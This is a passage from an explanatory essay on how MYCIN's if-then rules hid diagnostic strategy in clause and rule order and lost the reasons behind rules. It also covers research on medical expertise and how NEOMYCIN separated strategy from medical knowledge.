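3. Consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms that the treatment should cover.

The conclusion of Rule 092 is to determine the best treatment, and the clauses in its premise are instructions. Whether a patient is an alcoholic doesn't depend on anyone asking, but a clause saying that the circumstantial evidence has been considered becomes true only when the program considers it during the consultation. Clancey calls Rule 092 a task rule to distinguish it from rules that draw inferences, and describes it as more of a procedure than a logical conjunction.

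The third clause sends the interpreter to Rules 535 and 543. Moving it to the front would leave the premise logically equivalent, but MYCIN would then look for clues such as alcoholism and steroids before asking what organisms the laboratory had grown.

### A nine-step plan that no rule contains

Together, the goal rule, the context clauses and the interpreter produce a diagnostic plan. Clancey recovered it by drawing the rules as a tree, with the goal rule at the top and each goal above the goals that its rules depend on. The interpreter follows each branch to the bottom before it starts on the next one. Clancey listed the goals in the order in which it reaches a final decision on them:

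1. Is there an infection?
2. Is it bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), cystitis (an infection of the bladder) or meningitis?
3. Are any of the cultures contaminated?
4. Do any of the cultures show significant growth?
5. What is the identity of the organism?
6. Is there an infection? (settled in step 1)
7. Does the patient have meningitis? (settled in step 2)
8. Is the meningitis bacterial?
9. Which specific bacteria should the treatment cover?

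Step 3 comes before step 4 because of rules such as Rule 032, which van Melle's chapter shows in use. Under that rule, an organism is significant if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant. To decide whether an organism is significant, the interpreter therefore has to determine whether it is a contaminant, and it tries every rule on contamination before returning to significance.

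The first five steps deal with organisms that the laboratory has grown, and the last four with organisms that the physician can only infer. Both parts move from the general to the particular, from infection to a kind of infection to an organism. This is a sensible way to diagnose, and Clancey thought it could help a student, though it was not a complete model of how physicians think.

MYCIN cannot teach the plan, however, because no rule contains it. The instruction to start with the general category is spread over the goal rule, the opening clauses of many other rules, and the interpreter's method of finishing one branch before starting another. A physician who keeps typing WHY from step 8 can reach the top of the chain without finding a statement that the program works from the general to the particular. The trace also shows only the branch that leads to the current question, whereas the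 plan depends on the order of the branches.

The plan is fragile for the same reason. A maintainer who reorders the opening clauses of a rule may change when the interpreter pursues a goal, and has no written plan to check the edit against. Clancey reports that it took many hours with the original authors to unravel the rules for NEOMYCIN, a later version of the program that states its strategy separately.

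### Rules that test their own conclusion

In the alcoholic rule, order affects only the questions. In some other rules it affects the conclusion as well. Rule 086 concerns aerobicity, that is, whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen:

If
1. the aerobicity of the organism is not known, and
2. the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago,

then the organism either needs oxygen (0.5) or can grow with or without it (0.5).

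Rule 086 mentions aerobicity in both its premise and its conclusion. The MYCIN team called such rules self-referencing. Without special treatment, the interpreter would loop forever, because it would try Rule 086 to find the aerobicity, and the rule's first clause requires the aerobicity, so it would try Rule 086 again. Shortliffe solved this by having the interpreter try the ordinary rules for each goal first, mark the goal as investigated, and only then try the self-referencing rules.

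Suppose MYCIN has used an ordinary rule to conclude, with a certainty of 0.7, that the organism cannot grow with oxygen. When the interpreter then tries Rule 086, the aerobicity is known, so the first clause fails and the conclusion stands. If the interpreter had tried Rule 086 first, the first clause would have been true, and MYCIN would have added 0.5 for each of two incompatible answers. The rule is reasonable only as a last resort, but nothing in its text shows that it is tried last.

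Clancey worked out a general principle behind this rule: if nothing has been observed, consider situations that give no visible sign. For example, an organism may not have appeared in the culture because it grows slowly. Another self-referencing rule treats a round organism as gram-positive if its stain is unknown, and the principle behind it is to assume the most probable situation. MYCIN contains both rules but does not contain either principle.

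Some self-referencing rules also screen questions. One expert told the MYCIN team that he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already suspected that organism. Rule 040 therefore requires that the culture came from blood, that the organism may be *Pseudomonas*, and that the patient has the lesions. If all three hold, the rule supports *Pseudomonas* with a certainty factor of 0.8. The second clause has the same purpose as the age clause in Rule 535, but it works only if the interpreter has already tried the ordinary rules about the organism's identity.

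Shortliffe acknowledged that if several self-referencing rules for the same goal succeed, the order in which the interpreter tries them can still change the final certainty factor. He claimed only to have kept the effect small.

### The order nobody chose

Authors chose the order of clauses for a reason, even if they did not record it, but the order of the rules simply follows their numbers. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, called the rule order "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

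In the consultation with the surgery questions, MYCIN asks about neurosurgery for Rule 511, then whether the patient lives in a crowded environment (Rule 533), is an alcoholic (Rule 535), caught the infection in hospital (Rule 545), has had the spleen removed (Rule 559) and has burns (Rule 578). The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both bear on *Diplococcus*, but MYCIN asks about other matters in between. It does so only because the rule about the spleen has a higher number, though a student might think it had dropped the hypothesis and then found a reason to return to it. Similarly, MYCIN asks about crowding before alcoholism only because someone entered Rule 533 before Rule 535.

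The builders could accept this because the order of ordinary rules does not alter the conclusions. The interpreter tries every relevant rule, unless one settles the matter with certainty, and the formula for combining certainty factors gives the same total in any order. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* counts this as an advantage, since the experts did not need to think about order when they contributed rules. Van Melle likewise wrote that people could add, delete or modify rules without drastically affecting the system's performance. That is a fair description of the system's advice, but the order of the rules does affect the order in which it asks questions.

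Physicians were used to discussing the site, timing and method of collection of a culture as soon as someone mentioned it, and they complained when MYCIN did not. In response, the team gave MYCIN lists of standard questions to ask whenever a new culture or organism came up, accepting that some answers might prove unnecessary. They later developed metarules, which are rules about which other rules to use and when.

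A builder can explain a clause's position by asking the author for the reason, as Clancey did. There is no such reason for rule order, so to explain it the builder has to devise a strategy that the program never had.

### Writing the dependency as a rule

Clancey points out that any screening relation can be written as a separate rule, and that some in MYCIN were, so the if-then format did not force MYCIN's rule writers to hide these relations. One such rule was that a patient who has not had surgery has not had cardiac surgery. Rules 343 and 395, from J. Smith's consultation, have the same negative form.

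The builders could also have written the assumption about children as a rule, "If the patient is under 13, the patient is not an alcoholic (0.9)", and deleted the age clause from Rule 535. For the five-year-old, the interpreter would then reach the clause about alcoholism and make it a goal. If the builders had marked alcoholism as something to infer before asking, the interpreter would try the new rule, obtain the age, and conclude that the child is not an alcoholic. Rule 535 would then fail without the interpreter asking the physician about alcoholism.

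This version has several advantages over the clause:

- Every other rule that mentions alcoholism benefits from the same assumption, so its author does not have to remember it.
- A physician who asks how MYCIN ruled out alcoholism will see the assumption as a sentence and can disagree with it.
- The assumption has its own certainty factor.
- For a 16-year-old the new rule does not apply, so MYCIN asks the question, and a yes allows Rule 535 to contribute.

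Clancey concluded that all screening clauses should have been separate rules or part of an explicit hierarchy, and that MYCIN was inconsistent in this respect. For screening, the gap came from what the rule writers chose to write down. The rule format still made the omission easy, because a well-placed clause prevented the unwanted question as well as an explicit relation would have, and took less effort.

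This solution does not extend to the whole diagnostic plan. A separate rule can state that a patient without meningitis does not have bacterial meningitis. But the instruction to work from the general to the particular concerns what the program should do next, and MYCIN's medical rules draw conclusions only about patients, cultures, organisms and drugs. Rule 092 gets around this by writing instructions as conditions, which form a plan only because of the order they are listed in.

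### What makes one form more explicit

In 1993 Clancey questioned the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, on which much of his analysis had rested. He compared the age clause with a rule stating that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism was in either case, so he asked in what sense the rule's meaning was more explicit. He wrote that it took him many years to realise that a representation has no single meaning of its own.

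His doubt is sound if "explicit" means that the program understands the assumption. In MYCIN, "alcoholic" is a label with a number attached, and moving it from a clause to a rule adds no understanding. But the separate rule is more explicit than the clause in practical terms, because other rules can use the assumption, the explanation commands can display it, and someone can edit it without changing anything else. The rule's four advantages depend on these properties and do not require understanding.

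Clancey also came to see a drawback to spelling out implicit knowledge. A builder could replace the advice to ask a general question before a specific one with the conditions that justify it, for example that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need to know how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It would also stop following the advice in situations the builder had not foreseen, where the advice might still have been useful. Even so, Clancey credited the idea of implicit knowledge with prompting him to list and study relations such as clause order, on which the program's correct operation depended.

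### The same device in Prolog

Programmers who use Prolog face a similar choice. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, with the conclusion written first and the symbol `:-` standing for "if". The interpreter works backward from a goal, tries the rules from top to bottom, and checks each premise from left to right. An exclamation mark, called a cut, stops it from trying any later rules for the same goal. A common way to find the larger of two numbers uses two lines:

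```
max(X, Y, X) :- X >= Y, !.
max(X, Y, Y).
```

In the first line, the larger of X and Y is X if X is at least as great as Y. In the second, the larger is Y, with no condition. Taken alone, the second line is false, since it makes 2 the larger of 3 and 2. The programmer relies on the interpreter to reach it only after the first line has failed, so the missing condition, that X is less than Y, is expressed only by the order of the lines. Some rule lists that programs learn from data use order in the same way.

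If a user asks for the larger of 3 and 2, the program correctly answers 3. But if the user asks whether 2 is the larger, it answers yes. The first line cannot match this question because 3 and 2 would have to be the same number, so the interpreter never reaches the cut and moves on to the second line, which matches.

Here the hidden dependency produces a false answer, which is worse than an awkward question. The repair is to write the condition into the second line:

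```
max(X, Y, Y) :- X < Y.
```

Each line is now true on its own, and the program answers both questions correctly whichever line comes first.

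## Knowledge lost while the rules are being written

A maintainer can at least study the order of MYCIN's clauses, but much of the knowledge behind a rule does not appear in the system. An expert or programmer uses it to write the rule, the finished rule works without it, and nobody enters it. Builders of expert systems often called such rules "compiled knowledge", by analogy with a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions that run fast but are hard to read. They used "compiled" for several ways of losing the reason for a rule, and a builder who wants to recover the reason has to know which one occurred.

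### What people meant by "compiled"

Keller's *In Defense of Compilation* (1990) traces the term "knowledge compilation" to Neves and Anderson, who used it for a process in human problem solving. Their chapter appeared in Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), a collection of papers from a 1980 symposium.

Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982) describes how a beginner performs a task by interpreting facts about it, and how practice builds those facts into procedures that the person carries out directly. Composition merges a sequence of if-then steps into one, and proceduralization builds facts into the steps themselves. On this account, a pharmacologist who had often worked through the four-step chain about tetracycline would come to jump straight from "young child" to "do not prescribe" (composition), and the age of 8 would replace the condition that the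 teeth are still forming (proceduralization). Because such an expert once knew the skipped steps, patient questioning might bring them back.

Other experts may never have learned the reasoning behind their rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe the work on Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the parts that move paper through copiers. Some of the engineers knew only the standard approaches, while others could argue for one design over another, and the difference was clearest in unusual problems. An engineer who knows only the standard approach can state a good rule but cannot give the reason for it when asked, so the builder has to find another expert or read the research.

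A programmer can also use reasoning without recording it in the code. Bobrow and colleagues give the example of an ordinary payroll program, which embodies a good deal of knowledge about taxes. It can calculate the tax due, but it cannot tell an employee how much two more deductions would save, because the programmer built in the knowledge for only one purpose. The programmer had the reasoning in mind when writing the code, and a note would have preserved it.

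Finally, a program can do the condensing. After a 1986 workshop on the subject, the term also covered automatically transforming explicit but slow knowledge into forms that are faster to use but harder to inspect. Such a program can record how it derived each result, and Keller relied on this when he defended the technique against Randall Davis, who considered it misguided.

### Changes that keep knowledge and changes that discard it

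Keller gives eight examples of the transformations involved. Four preserve the content of the knowledge and four alter it.

| Transformation | What it does | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Removes redundancy, such as a condition that appears twice | Preserves |
| Macro-operator formation | Creates one operation that has the effect of several in sequence | Preserves |
| Pre-computation | Stores the result of a calculation for later use | Preserves |
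| Partial evaluation | Specialises a program by using known limits on its inputs | Preserves |
| Threshold application | Turns a measurement into a yes-or-no feature by means of a cut-off | Alters |
| Qualitative transformation | Replaces an equation in numbers with one about directions of change | Alters |
| Information elimination | Ignores information that is costly to use and adds little accuracy | Alters |
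| Functional approximation | Treats a result as if it did not depend on one of its inputs | Alters |

Even the first four can remove an explanation. Someone who merges the tetracycline chain into one rule gets the same prescriptions as before, but the merged rule leaves out calcium and teeth. Keller counts reduced transparency among the usual results of compilation. The last four do more damage, because the simplified version can give different answers from the original. A maintainer who sees only the simplified version cannot tell where the two differ.

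### The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a dosing program from MIT, shows what a programmer's omissions look like to a user. Pauker, Silverman and Gorry developed it to help physicians prescribe digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. A helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and patients vary widely in their sensitivity, so the program looked for conditions that make a patient more sensitive and lowered the dose in advance. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) examined the explanations that a revised version of the program could give.

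One of the conditions is a high level of calcium in the blood. The program could translate its own code into English, and its account of the calcium check comes down to this:

1. If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium through a vein, set the reduction factor for high calcium to 0.75 and add high calcium to the reasons for a reduction.
2. Otherwise, set the factor to 1.00 and remove high calcium from the reasons.

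The program multiplied the dose by the factor, so a patient with a calcium level of 11 got three quarters of the dose that the same patient would have got at a level of 10. If the physician typed "why" when the program prompted for the calcium level, it displayed a chain of goals, much as MYCIN did. The chain showed that the program was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

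Neither answer gives the medical reason for the check. Calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from the node that normally sets its pace. When several parts set the pace at once, the heart can go into ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. High calcium therefore adds to this danger of digitalis, and so does low potassium, which also increases automaticity.

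This fact about automaticity justifies lowering the dose, but it does not explain why the factor is 0.75 and not 0.7, or why the reduction is the same at a calcium level of 11 as at 14. The check makes two of the simplifications on Keller's list, since it applies a threshold at 10 and ignores how far the calcium level exceeds it. Whoever wrote it may have had good reasons for both, but the code does not record them.

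The translations also included material that no physician needed. For a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, the program reported four operations:

- It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
- It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions".
- It set the reduction factor to 0.67.
- It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

Only the third affects the dose. Swartout describes the others as mostly record keeping, which the program needed in order to remember why it had made a reduction, something a physician would remember without thinking. The explanation routines translated the code as it stood, so they gave the record keeping as much space as the medical content. They also left the reader to infer the main point, that the program was going to lower the dose, from a "factor of reduction."

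In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and put their questions to him aloud. One of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The program had acted on the fact that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but Swartout had to explain this himself. The trials were informal and he did not analyse them statistically, but they show that users asked for justifications unprompted.

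Swartout compares such a program to a person who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why it contains baking powder. The cake turns out well as long as nothing changes, but if the baking powder runs out, the cook needs to know what it does to replace it. Similarly, a maintainer needs to know why the advisor checks for calcium to work out that it should also check for a new drug that increases automaticity.

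The old advisor was a step-by-step procedure rather than a collection of rules like MYCIN, but it also lacked justifications. This suggests that the if-then format did not cause the loss. Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that rebuilt much of the advisor and kept the reasoning behind each step.

### Two judgements in one number

Some knowledge is lost even though the rule seems to record it. For example, the certainty factor in one of MYCIN's causal rules combines how likely an organism is with how important it is to consider for treatment. An expert might give an organism 0.4 because it is fairly likely, or because it is unlikely but too dangerous to leave untreated. Either is a good reason to prescribe a drug against it, so the advice can be right in both cases, but the number doesn't show which reason the expert had.

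The difference matters when medical knowledge changes. If new figures show that an organism has become rarer, a maintainer should lower the part of the number that expresses likelihood. If a safer drug appears, the case for treating an unlikely infection becomes stronger, although the infection is no more likely. With only the combined number, the maintainer cannot make either correction without guessing how much of it to change.

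The blend also fits badly with MYCIN's arithmetic. Suppose the evidence in each of two rules for the same organism justifies a factor of 0.2, but the expert enters 0.4 in both because the organism is often fatal. If both premises are certain, MYCIN combines the factors as 0.4 + 0.4 × (1 - 0.4) = 0.64, instead of 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 - 0.2) = 0.36. The formula is meant for independent pieces of evidence, but here it counts the danger of the disease twice, even though that danger is not evidence that the patient has it.

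A rule could have carried two numbers, which the program would combine only when choosing a drug. Interviewing the expert would be a bigger obstacle than changing the format, because the expert would have to separate two judgements that a practising physician usually makes together.

### A goal that changed its meaning

A goal in MYCIN can keep its name while its meaning shifts. Clancey calls this "concept broadening". His example is "significance", which came to include both evidence that the patient has an infection and evidence that the culture is free of contamination.

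Whether a patient has an infection and whether the organism in a blood sample is a contaminant are separate questions. A very sick patient may well have an infection even though the organism in the sample came from the skin, and an uncontaminated sample may contain an organism that is doing the patient no harm. In MYCIN, findings about how sick the patient is and about the quality of the culture both contribute to the certainty of "significant". A physician who asks how the program reached that conclusion will see the rules, but not that they bear on different questions. Someone who writes a new rule with "the organism is significant" in its premise cannot be sure which of the two meanings it will test.

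Clancey attributes the drift to missing intermediate concepts. A rule author with a useful finding attaches it to an existing goal that it ought to influence. The advice stays correct, so testing does not reveal that the goal has become vague. The builders could have prevented this within the rule format by defining "evidence of infection" and "uncontaminated culture" as separate goals. But Clancey warns that this requires experts to classify their own knowledge carefully, and that they may need considerable help.

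### Whether the physicians knew the reasons

Many of the physicians whom Clancey's team questioned could not justify rules that they followed. Some answers came so slowly and tentatively that the physicians were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Clancey concluded that MYCIN's rules were mostly patterns that had evolved to cope with ordinary cases, rather than chains of reasoning that the rule writers had deliberately condensed. He also suspected that experts' habit of going directly from findings to diagnoses had discouraged rule writers from introducing concepts such as leukopenia.

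A physician who answers hesitantly may have learned the causes and stopped using them, or may only ever have learned the association. If the physicians still had the knowledge, better interviews could have recovered it. Psychologists have studied this question directly in doctors.

### What experienced doctors retain

Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, argue that doctors keep their causal knowledge but stop reasoning through it. Medical students first learn detailed networks of causes. As they see patients, they group the details under a few broader concepts, a process Schmidt and Boshuizen call encapsulation. They compare encapsulation to knowledge compilation, but use a new term to stress that the original knowledge remains accessible.

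In one experiment, people at different stages of medical training explained a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart. Fourth-year students tried to account for almost every detail, often in terms of basic physiology. Specialists in internal medicine used a few condensed concepts, such as sepsis and embolism, and did not mention bacteria or inflammation. Rules based on the specialists' explanations would be close to MYCIN's.

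Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, tested encapsulation against two other explanations, that experts lose much of their biomedical knowledge and that they keep it but no longer use it in diagnosis. Twenty people at different levels of expertise thought aloud while reading the signs and symptoms of a patient with pancreatitis from 20 cards. They then gave a diagnosis and explained the underlying disease process.

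Students mentioned more biomedical facts than experts while thinking aloud. But the overlap between what people said during the diagnosis and in their later explanation rose from 14.9% among novices to 56.2% among experts. Boshuizen and Schmidt took this as a sign that the experts' clinical concepts were tied to the underlying causes. The experts also showed more in-depth biomedical knowledge than the others, which makes it less likely that the overlap came merely from experts repeating themselves. The main weakness is that the experiment had only 20 participants and one fairly routine case.

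Vimla Patel and her colleagues found that physicians gave more explanations based on disease processes when a case was outside their speciality, which suggests that they return to the causes in unfamiliar cases. This may help to reconcile encapsulation with the hesitation of the physicians in Clancey's interviews. His team asked them to justify familiar rules, and a puzzling case might have drawn out more of the causes. Even then, a physician might have been coming up with a reason on the spot.

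Patel's early work led her to argue instead that basic science and clinical knowledge form two separate domains, and that clinical knowledge cannot be embedded in basic science. She later allowed that biomedical knowledge can help to make sense of findings in uncertain cases. Correlational studies have not settled the matter. De Bruin and colleagues found that in the best-fitting statistical model, basic science knowledge predicted clinical knowledge, which in turn predicted accurate diagnosis. But the links were only moderate among experts (0.31 to 0.43), where we would expect stronger links if causal knowledge were essential to expertise. A study of veterinary medicine, *Basic science knowledge underlies clinical science knowledge and clinical problem solving*, similarly found only an indirect connection between newly acquired basic science and problem solving.

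Encapsulation is also hard to measure. In *'Tell me what you know'* (Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), students in all six years of Brazilian medical courses had five minutes to write everything they knew about each of two diseases. Concepts that condensed a longer explanation were rare in every year, and two raters often disagreed about which concepts counted. The study included no experienced doctors, so it cannot show whether such concepts become common later.

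### Students who learned causes

Experiments can show whether knowing the causes makes a difference, because the researcher decides who learns them. In *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis*, Woods, Brooks and Norman (2005) taught 36 undergraduates about four types of neurological disorder. One group learned how each disorder produces its symptoms, and the other learned how probable each symptom is in each disorder. The second group learned something close to a set of MYCIN rules.

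In *The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis* (2006), Woods, Neville and colleagues repeated the comparison with 58 medical students and real diseases, such as myasthenia gravis and lupus. All the students read about the same symptoms. One group also read what causes those symptoms, and the other read facts such as prevalence and prognosis, which made the texts about equally long. After studying for 15 to 20 minutes, the students diagnosed 12 written cases, and a week later they diagnosed 12 new ones without studying again.

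Lisk, Agur and Woods (2016), in *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning*, used a similar design with massage therapy students and four disorders that affect the hand. They analysed the results of 43 students.

| Experiment | Correct at once, causes vs comparison | Correct a week later, causes vs comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues, 36 undergraduates | No difference | 52% vs 43% |
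| Woods and colleagues, 58 medical students | 71% vs 70% | 62% vs 51% |
| Lisk and colleagues, 43 massage therapy students | 73% vs 58% | 65% vs 46% |

In the first two experiments, the groups performed about equally at first, but the group that learned causes was ahead a week later. The medical students in both groups remembered the symptoms about equally well after the delay (6.13 and 6.00 out of 8), so better recall of the symptoms does not explain the gap. The researchers suggested that knowing the causes helped students judge which symptoms mattered most. In the 2016 experiment, the group that learned causes was ahead from the start, and both groups' scores then fell. This result supports teaching causes, but it is weaker evidence that knowing them protects against forgetting. The group that learned causes had also scored somewhat higher on a test before the lesson (48% against 39%),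 though the difference was not statistically significant.

Lisk and colleagues also tested whether the students could justify a diagnosis. A week after the lesson, they told the students the correct diagnosis for a pictured hand and asked them to explain it to the patient. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students who had learned causes averaged 3.9 and the others 3.1. Those who had learned causes typically named a key feature of the disease but added an incorrect one, while the others typically named a correct feature shared by several diseases. Neither group gave good explanations on average, but the causal lesson helped students pick out what distinguished one disease from another.

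All these learners were novices, so the experiments cannot show where experienced physicians' rules came from. Part of the benefit also would not carry over to a program such as MYCIN, which does not forget its rules. Evidence from unusual cases is more relevant to programs. Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007), in *The role of biomedical knowledge in diagnosis of difficult clinical cases*, taught novices a set of artificial diseases, again either with causes or as lists of features. The students who knew the causes did better on cases that contained irrelevant findings or described symptoms in unfamiliar terms. A week later, they still did better on the cases with unfamiliar terms.

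## Separating the diagnostic strategy from the rules

GUIDON, the tutoring program that Clancey built on MYCIN's rules, discussed a patient with a medical student and compared the student's reasoning with MYCIN's. GUIDON's failures led him to design a new system that keeps the plan for reaching a diagnosis separate from the medical rules.

### What GUIDON could not teach

GUIDON kept its about 200 teaching rules separate from the medical rules. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, reports that it took about an hour to make GUIDON work with the rules of SACON, a program that advises engineers on structural analysis.

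GUIDON could also infer which rules a student probably knew. In one case, a student suggested *Pseudomonas* for a patient with burns and a hospital-acquired infection. MYCIN's rules also link hospital-acquired infections to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. Because the student had mentioned neither, GUIDON concluded that the student was thinking of the burns.

GUIDON did worse when a student proposed *Neisseria* because the patient was 34. It replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, although one of MYCIN's rules links that organism to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other clauses, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON could only compare the student's answer with MYCIN's conclusions.

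The rule does not indicate that age is the medical evidence. In Rule 535, the alcoholic rule, a similar clause about age only prevents a silly question. GUIDON could not distinguish these two uses.

The student had also gone straight from a few tentative signs of meningitis to a likely organism, whereas MYCIN would have settled the broader questions first. To respond sensibly, GUIDON needed information about which clause contained the evidence and why a physician might reasonably jump ahead.

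### Metarules that set the order

MYCIN already had a way to state some strategy, because Davis had added metarules. Davis and Buchanan (1977), in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, explain that the interpreter first fetches the list of rules that bear on a goal and then looks for metarules attached to that goal. These can drop rules that are unlikely to be useful or move some ahead of others. Meta-Rule 002 reads, in slightly simplified English:

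If
1. the infection is a pelvic abscess, and
2. some rules mention Enterobacteriaceae in their premise, and
3. some rules mention gram-positive rods in their premise,

then there is evidence (0.4) that the interpreter should try the first group of rules before the second.

With this metarule, the order in which someone entered the rules no longer decides which group comes first. Davis and Buchanan preferred metarules to bare priority numbers. If a programmer gives one group priority 6 and another priority 5, a maintainer cannot tell whether the first group is more useful or has to come first. Someone who later lowers the 6 for an unrelated reason may accidentally reverse the order.

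But Meta-Rule 002 does not state the reasons for its order. According to Clancey, the principle behind it is to consider the common causes of a disorder first. The order also depends on the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often than gram-positive rods do. An infection with different common causes would need its own metarule, based on the same unstated principle.

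Davis could have stated the principle in a metarule. His Meta-Rule 003 states a general policy without any medical terms. It makes the interpreter try rules that do not mention the current goal in their premise before rules that do, which is the order Shortliffe had built into the interpreter for self-referencing rules. However, the metarule does not include a reason for this policy.

MYCIN could not have used a general metarule about common causes, because its rules did not label any cause as common. The rules also did not distinguish findings from hypotheses, or causes from subtypes. MYCIN treated all the organisms as possible answers to a single goal, so it could not focus on one at a time.

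### Learning the strategy from a teacher

In 1980, Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger began recording interviews and classes with Timothy Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett used few medical terms in his advice on diagnosis. He told students to ask general questions before narrowing down, and warned them against "leaving out the important things on top". He also moved easily between principles and cases. After telling students to consider serious causes as well as common ones, he asked, "What is a serious infection that can get in your throat?"

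This gave Clancey a model for NEOMYCIN, in which a general procedure looks up the answers to such questions in a separate body of medical knowledge. Clancey found that he could follow the procedure without knowing much medicine. He knew to consider the serious and common causes of a disease even when he did not know what they were.

### How NEOMYCIN divides the knowledge

Clancey and Letsinger (1981) describe the first version of NEOMYCIN. Its medical knowledge includes a taxonomy of diseases that starts with broad categories such as infection, cancer and trauma. Meningitis comes under infection and divides into acute and chronic forms, then into more specific causes.

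MYCIN did not need such breadth, because its users already suspected meningitis and had ordered the tests. NEOMYCIN starts from complaints such as a headache, so it has to consider competing diseases. The taxonomy stops where a finer distinction would not change the treatment. For example, it does not divide viral meningitis into kinds, because physicians treat them all the same way.

Labelled relations connect the diseases and findings:

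| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Subtype | Chronic meningitis is a kind of meningitis |
| Cause | A mass in the brain raises the pressure there |
| Trigger | A stiff neck and a headache together suggest meningitis |
| Screen | A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed |
| Follow-up question | If there are abnormal neurological signs, ask how long they have lasted |
| Enabling step | A patient must come into contact with tuberculosis to get tuberculous meningitis |
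| Unusual cause | Gram-negative rods are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis |

The diagnostic procedure consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or refining it into narrower ones. Each task has an ordered list of metarules, a focus (the finding, hypothesis or rule it is working on) and a stopping condition. The metarules refer to the relations and use variables in place of medical terms. For example, if two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, such as how far they spread, one metarule has the program ask a question that distinguishes them. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 metarules in 29 tasks, and about 170 relations.

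Separating the strategy from the rules also removes repetition. Rule 535 applies only when the evidence is circumstantial, and MYCIN had a companion rule that gave alcoholism less weight when the laboratory had seen organisms. MYCIN had 40 such pairs of rules, all based on the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts beside laboratory evidence. NEOMYCIN has separate rules for weighing evidence, so each link between a finding and a disease no longer has to specify when it applies.

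NEOMYCIN's metarules are still if-then rules, so if-then rules can express a diagnostic strategy. But to produce NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger had to change MYCIN's interpreter as well as its rules, because the interpreter could not ask follow-up questions or try rules selectively. They also had to add the relations, which MYCIN's rule language could not label.

### From bacterial meningitis to a question

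Suppose NEOMYCIN is considering bacterial meningitis and has already dealt with the common causes. Clancey describes what happens next:

1. The task of pursuing a hypothesis reaches the metarule "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them."
2. The program looks up the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*.
3. It adds all three to its list of hypotheses and starts with gram-negative rods.
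4. It finds that leukopenia would be relevant evidence. It first asks a more general question, whether the patient is a compromised host.

If the knowledge base lists no unusual causes for a disease, the metarule does not apply. The metarule for common causes comes earlier in the list, and the builders marked that order as deliberate.

MYCIN asked J. Smith's physician the same question, but its answers to WHY revealed no plan. NEOMYCIN asks the question to investigate gram-negative rods, as part of the task of pursuing the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.

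Hasling's *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System* distinguishes two ways of explaining such a step. A concrete explanation refers to the current case, for example that the program is asking about resistance to infection because it is considering gram-negative rods as a cause of Smith's meningitis. An abstract explanation gives a principle that also applies to other cases, such as considering the unusual causes of a disorder after the common ones. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, by Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, attributes NEOMYCIN's ability to give abstract explanations to the separation of strategy from medical knowledge.

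The program also leaves out steps that would not help the user. It mentions a task if the task moved attention to something new, for example from a list of diseases to one of them, and skips tasks that only apply rules. The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor could not choose which steps to mention in this way.

### Why each question came up

Clancey and Letsinger also print a trace of a simple case, a four-year-old boy with double vision and a headache. The first two questions record who he is and what is wrong. The others come up for various reasons:

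| Question | Answer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How many days has he had neurological signs? | 13 | Follow-up to the double vision, which helps to separate acute from chronic meningitis |
| 4. Does he have a stiff neck? | Yes | With the headache, it would trigger meningitis |
| 5. Does he have a fever? | Yes | The program has not yet checked for infection, the broader category |
| 6. Do the signs point to one place in the brain? | No | A brain abscess is localised and chronic meningitis is not |
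| 7. Is he at risk of tuberculosis? | Yes | Contact is the enabling step for tuberculous meningitis |
| 8. Is he a compromised host? | Yes | A "no" would rule out leukaemia, which would be evidence for the fungus *Cryptococcus* |
| 9. Is he immunosuppressed? | Leukaemia | The answer to question 8 did not settle the matter |
| 10. Has he been where *Coccidioides* is common? | No | Contact is the enabling step for this fungus too |
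| 11. Is he taking any medication? | No | The program has run out of specific questions |
| 12. Has he been in hospital recently? | No | The program has run out of specific questions |

MYCIN asks only the questions needed to evaluate its current rule, while NEOMYCIN can ask questions to follow up on a new finding, compare two diseases, or look for something it may have missed. NEOMYCIN's trace gives the reason for each question, so a student could learn from it when to ask that question.

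The version that produced this trace had only one or two rules for each hypothesis. It could not, for example, investigate a tumour as a cause of raised pressure in the brain. The trace is therefore good evidence of how the strategy works but weak evidence of how well the program diagnoses.

### Control steps without reasons

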